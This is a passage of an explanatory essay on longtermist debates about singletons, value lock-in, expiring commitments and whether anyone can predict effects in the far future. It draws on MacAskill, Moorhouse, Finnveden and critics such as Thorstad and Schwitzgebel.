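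The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although it depends on who creates the singleton and how. A treaty among democracies and a secret coup would have very different chances of producing a good one. The calculation also leaves out the harm done in creating a singleton, which could include a war. And people with different values would disagree about which singletons were good, so those in power might be far too confident that theirs was.

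Finally, a multipolar world can still become a singleton later, while a singleton may be impossible to undo. Suppose *p*, the chance that a singleton would be good, is 70 per cent, and a bad singleton is worth −1. Creating the singleton now has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 for a multipolar world. But if people could first find out whether it would be good, and create it only if so, the expected value would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. Waiting would then be better unless it carried a risk of extinction of about 49 per cent or more. Nobody could expect to learn so much in advance, so the real benefit of waiting would be smaller. It would also disappear if a worse group was likely to create a singleton first.

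## What does lock-in mean for how good the long-run future can be?

The value of waiting before anyone creates a singleton depends on whether a multipolar world can still become one later. That option could disappear, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

### Two definitions of lock-in

Ord's *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define it in terms of uncertainty. In their definition, which was given earlier, far fewer outcomes remain likely after a lock-in.

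The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a government builds a machine to enforce its constitution, without any goal of amending it. The machine would still be able to amend it, so whether change is impossible, as Ord's definition requires, depends on whether the machine's own abilities count. *AGI and Lock-in* rejects Ord's definition because such questions are often hard to answer. Under the uncertainty definition, the constitution is locked in because the machine will almost certainly not amend it. MacAskill regards rulers who could change their society but never will as central examples of lock-in.

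Finnveden and colleagues mean the probability a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a person can't lock something in merely by becoming more confident about it.

They acknowledge a weakness in their definition. Two societies could each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping their present values for a million years, even if one has banned debate and the other has debated for 10,000 years and would still listen to a new argument. Both would count as equally locked in, though most people would think much better of the second.

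*AGI and Lock-in* focuses mainly on "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Two rival empires that would each keep their own ideology for ever would qualify, so lock-in doesn't require a single ruler or a single creed. It also doesn't have to be permanent, and would still count if it ended after a billion years when humanity's descendants met aliens.

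### A world locked into division

Many independent groups might send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination became permanently infeasible. *AGI and Lock-in* counts this as a lock-in. The colonists' values could keep changing, but no singleton would ever govern them all.

Suppose two waves of colonization leave Earth in opposite directions at 90 per cent of the speed of light. After 1,000 years their frontiers are 1,800 light years apart. As measured from Earth, a radio message from one frontier would take 18,000 years to catch up with the other, and the reply would take another 342,000 years. The two groups could hardly negotiate a treaty, let alone enforce one.

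The first division of territory among groups could also become permanent if star systems are much easier to hold than to capture. If stars go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will gain the most. An auction would favour the richest groups, and a carefully designed scheme would preserve any mistakes in its design. Owners could still trade or give stars away, but the starting shares would strongly influence the final ones.

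Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that this moment could come soon after superintelligence. In it, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies.

Avoiding a singleton is therefore not enough to keep every option open. People who wanted to preserve the choice would also have to prevent an uncontrolled departure from the solar system.

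### Is extinction the only permanent effect?

Many people who care about the distant future think that extinction is a special case because other effects of present choices will "wash out" as later events overwhelm them. MacAskill replies that extinction is less special than it looks and that the effects of other choices could last just as long.

He thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. At 50 per cent each, there is only a 25 per cent chance that the region would stay empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as it first seems, if the replacements were as good as we are.

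Someone who thinks it is worth more has to believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements, but the sceptic said nobody could compare the long-run quality of different civilisations. Judging a takeover by AI requires the same comparison, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. The figures are guesses, however. If each chance of replacement were 10 per cent, there would be an 81 per cent chance that the region stayed empty, and extinction would again look special.

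Another kind of choice can matter as much only if history could easily have gone the other way, the effect lasts for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we expect the future to be. MacAskill thinks several developments this century could produce such effects. One is institutions enforced by AGI, and others would remove the limits that have stopped people from controlling the future after their deaths.

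- **Immortality.** If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed minds.** A dictator who chose his citizens' preferences would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents might give their children the moral views of the day. Moral progress could then stop if it depends on new generations thinking differently.
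- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Other people might do something similar under social pressure.

The causes of past upheaval, such as new inventions and foreign rivals, may also weaken. MacAskill argues that past upheaval doesn't show that history will never settle, comparing history to a roulette ball that moves wildly before coming to rest.

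He estimates that the variance in the future's value, or how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Most of that fall would come from causes other than extinction or a loss of control to AI. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it implies that about two thirds of the variance will remain at the end of the century.

### How a good future could lose most of its value

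How much we lose by locking in a pleasant but imperfect world depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that very few are. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one at least half as valuable as that. By their measure, a future is half as valuable as the best one if getting it for certain is just as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

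They test this on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, mostly as they please, on an Earth restored to nature. Several flaws could still cost it most of its potential:

- If value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible.
- If people own digital minds as they now own software, most of the population may live much worse lives than they could. But if those minds can vote and multiply quickly, they may take control of society and discard distinctively human values.
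- If only pleasant experience matters, lives full of struggle and achievement waste resources. If knowledge and friendship also matter, a universe of blissful machines loses nearly everything.

The inhabitants might never notice such a flaw, particularly if they had designed themselves to be content.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be more like the product of its scores on several features than their sum. Suppose there are five features, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. One that scores 1 on four features and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, even though its average score is 0.82. If the scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the average future is worth about 0.03, and one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more.

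*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on an online forum, objects that there could be hundreds of factors. The average future might then have 10<sup>−20</sup> of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future vastly more important than surviving. But adding factors also lowers the best feasible score. With 100 factors in the same model, the 99.99th-percentile future scores about 10<sup>−29</sup>, and the average future is worth roughly a tenth of that. The model also assumes that good features can't make up for bad ones. If the five scores were added with equal weight instead, the future with one serious flaw would keep 82 per cent of its value.

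Moorhouse and MacAskill examine which moral views imply that a wide range of futures would be good enough. A view on which value rises in proportion to resources does not, because it requires people to use nearly all the resources within reach in almost exactly the best way.

An upper limit on value does not necessarily make a mostly-great future easier to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still rises almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny proportion of bad things across billions of galaxies can prevent a mostly-great future. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit is more forgiving, but it has the strange implication that a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, would become a mostly-great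 future if one small utopia were added.

They conclude that a mostly-great future is probably a narrow target, though they admit this isn't intuitively obvious. That conclusion implies that a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse that gamble has some reason to doubt the conclusion. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also notes that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than the present world.

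### Would reflection or trade correct the mistakes?

A narrow target is less worrying if people will aim at it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they will, partly because present agreement may be shallow. People agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their final aims more directly, those aims may diverge. A life designed for maximum pleasure might have little in common with one designed to satisfy as many desires as possible.

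People may not come to want the same things, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, most people may find the truth alien. They might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no moral facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently.

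Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but people might ask them only how to promote the views they already hold. Greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of those earnings.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose a large group would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the large group keeps the Milky Way and the small group gets the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. If they fought over all the galaxies with equal chances of winning, each could expect only half of what it wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains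 from Trade through Compromise* (2013) had already argued that rivals with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything.

Trade achieves less when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. If they start with equal shares, each can reach only half of its ideal, and they have little to exchange. They would do better by pursuing something both valued. For example, one side might want blissful beings and the other wise ones. If creating beings that were both blissful and wise gave each side 80 per cent as much value per unit of resources as creating its preferred kind, devoting all the resources to them would give each side 80 per cent of its ideal instead of 50.

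Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources for good and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If good and harm count equally, the future keeps 98 per cent of its value. But if each unit of harm counts 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

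Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing about them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They are also unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats.

Trade also requires somebody with the right values to have something to offer. A minority as small as one person in a million might be enough, but if a dictator or small group held all the power, probably nobody in power would have those values. MacAskill once put the future's expected value, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

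### Fixing a procedure instead of an outcome

Since nobody knows which outcome is best, a civilisation might lock in only the way it makes decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would prevent military coups and accidental corruption of the law, but still let voters change policies.

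But a procedure can determine much of the outcome. A government that designed its citizens to support it could win every honest election. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover how people create new minds as well as how they vote. Majority rule could also let a majority ban something it mildly disliked but a minority valued above everything else.

The outcome also depends on when people bargain. If everyone bargained over the future now, some people would settle for a comfortable life and leave most of the universe to others, but the same people might want ever more galaxies if they bargained after becoming enormously rich. Reflection also needs rules about how much weight to give first intuitions and how far people may move from their starting views. A well-informed observer might be able to predict the result from the timing and the rules, in which case choosing them would already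 lock in the values.

Fixing a procedure is still safer than fixing an outcome when the founders may have made a mistake they can't see, because the procedure gives later people a chance to find it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill wants to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than choose a narrow ideal in advance.

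### Does preventing lock-in require lock-in?

If voters can change anything about a world order, they can vote to end voting. Preventing that permanently means putting at least one rule beyond their reach. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values forever.

A permanent ban on making values permanent sounds paradoxical only if lock-in is all or nothing. Such a ban would fix one feature of the future and leave many others open. The German constitution similarly forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, but lets voters change the government and nearly all its policies.

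A more serious difficulty is that anyone can claim to be preventing something worse. MacAskill observes that a liberal might want to lock in liberal values for fear of a fascist takeover, and a fascist might want to do the same with fascism for fear of liberal democracy. One test of a protective rule is whether it also binds the people who wrote it. A ban that stopped everyone, including its founders, from making their values permanent would pass this test, but a ban on ideologies the government considers "dangerous" would not. Even a rule that passed would need a powerful enforcer, which could abuse its position like any other singleton.

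Protection against a bad lock-in may not have to last for ever. Suppose a civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of falling into a bad lock-in, and needs 10,000 years to decide what it values. The chance of a bad lock-in during that time is about 9.5 per cent. A safeguard that reduced the risk tenfold would lower it to about 1 per cent, and people could reconsider the safeguard after the 10,000 years. This works only if 10,000 years is long enough and the civilisation can still remove the safeguard at the end.

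### Commitments that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. In it, MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill finds the idea most compelling for questions that people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

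A law could expire after computers had done a certain amount of work, instead of after a certain number of years. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than humans, a law that lasted 20 years would bind them for 20,000 years of their own experience.

Expiry dates can also make agreement easier. MacAskill thinks Intelsat's temporary rules, which lasted nine years, helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

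Probes that have already left can't be recalled when an expiry date arrives, so he also proposes delaying large-scale settlement. A treaty could require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. Other limits on the use of space could take effect only if, for example, the space economy grew to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Diplomats might accept such clauses more readily now, while the territory seems worthless to most governments.

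What happens after a commitment lapses matters as much as when it lapses. If a ban on claiming stars expires with nothing to replace it, whoever has the fastest ships would benefit, and would therefore have a reason to block renewal.

### Can anyone predict effects this far ahead?

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how often the best choice depends on its effects in the distant future. He argues that the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance that it does as much good as saving more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and astronomical benefits add almost nothing to its expected value. Unforeseeable good and bad effects may also cancel out, and people may be unaware of the options that would help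 most.

Even enormous events can have little lasting effect. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's work cites studies of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam, where researchers could find no effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later.

Thorstad accepts that there may be exceptions, such as an American programme that has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Scientists can estimate how often such asteroids hit the Earth, and the programme's link to human survival is direct. There is nothing comparable to measure for choices about voting rules or the ownership of stars.

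MacAskill could reply that the bombed cities recovered because the countries around them survived and new generations rebuilt them. A world ruled by immortal minds would lack both sources of recovery. That reply supports the claim that effects could last, but does not show that anyone can tell in advance whether they will be good.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably believe that any present action will have a non-negligible positive influence in a billion years. To show how easy it is to invent a story about the far future, he constructs a case for nuclear war. If a war now had a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity but frightened the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century, humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. He does not recommend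 a war, but argues that people have no good way to tell such stories from more respectable ones.

If an action has a probability *p* of improving the future by some amount and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount, its expected value is (2*p* − 1) times that amount. At 51 per cent this is 2 per cent of the amount, which could be enormous, but at 50 per cent it is zero. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justify even the one extra percentage point on a scale of a billion years.

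Lock-in makes some of these predictions easier. If a regime that tortured its enemies could keep its values for a million years, a forecaster could expect a great deal of torture without tracing every later event. Knowing which actions today would make such a regime less likely is harder. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of an effort that succeeds in creating democracies but also leads to immediate space settlement, which could cause a serious loss of value. MacAskill expects that many of his own proposals will turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

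Temporary commitments require less foresight than permanent ones, because nobody has to know now which outcome is best. But they still depend on a prediction that the people who decide later will be at least as wise as those who postponed the decision.
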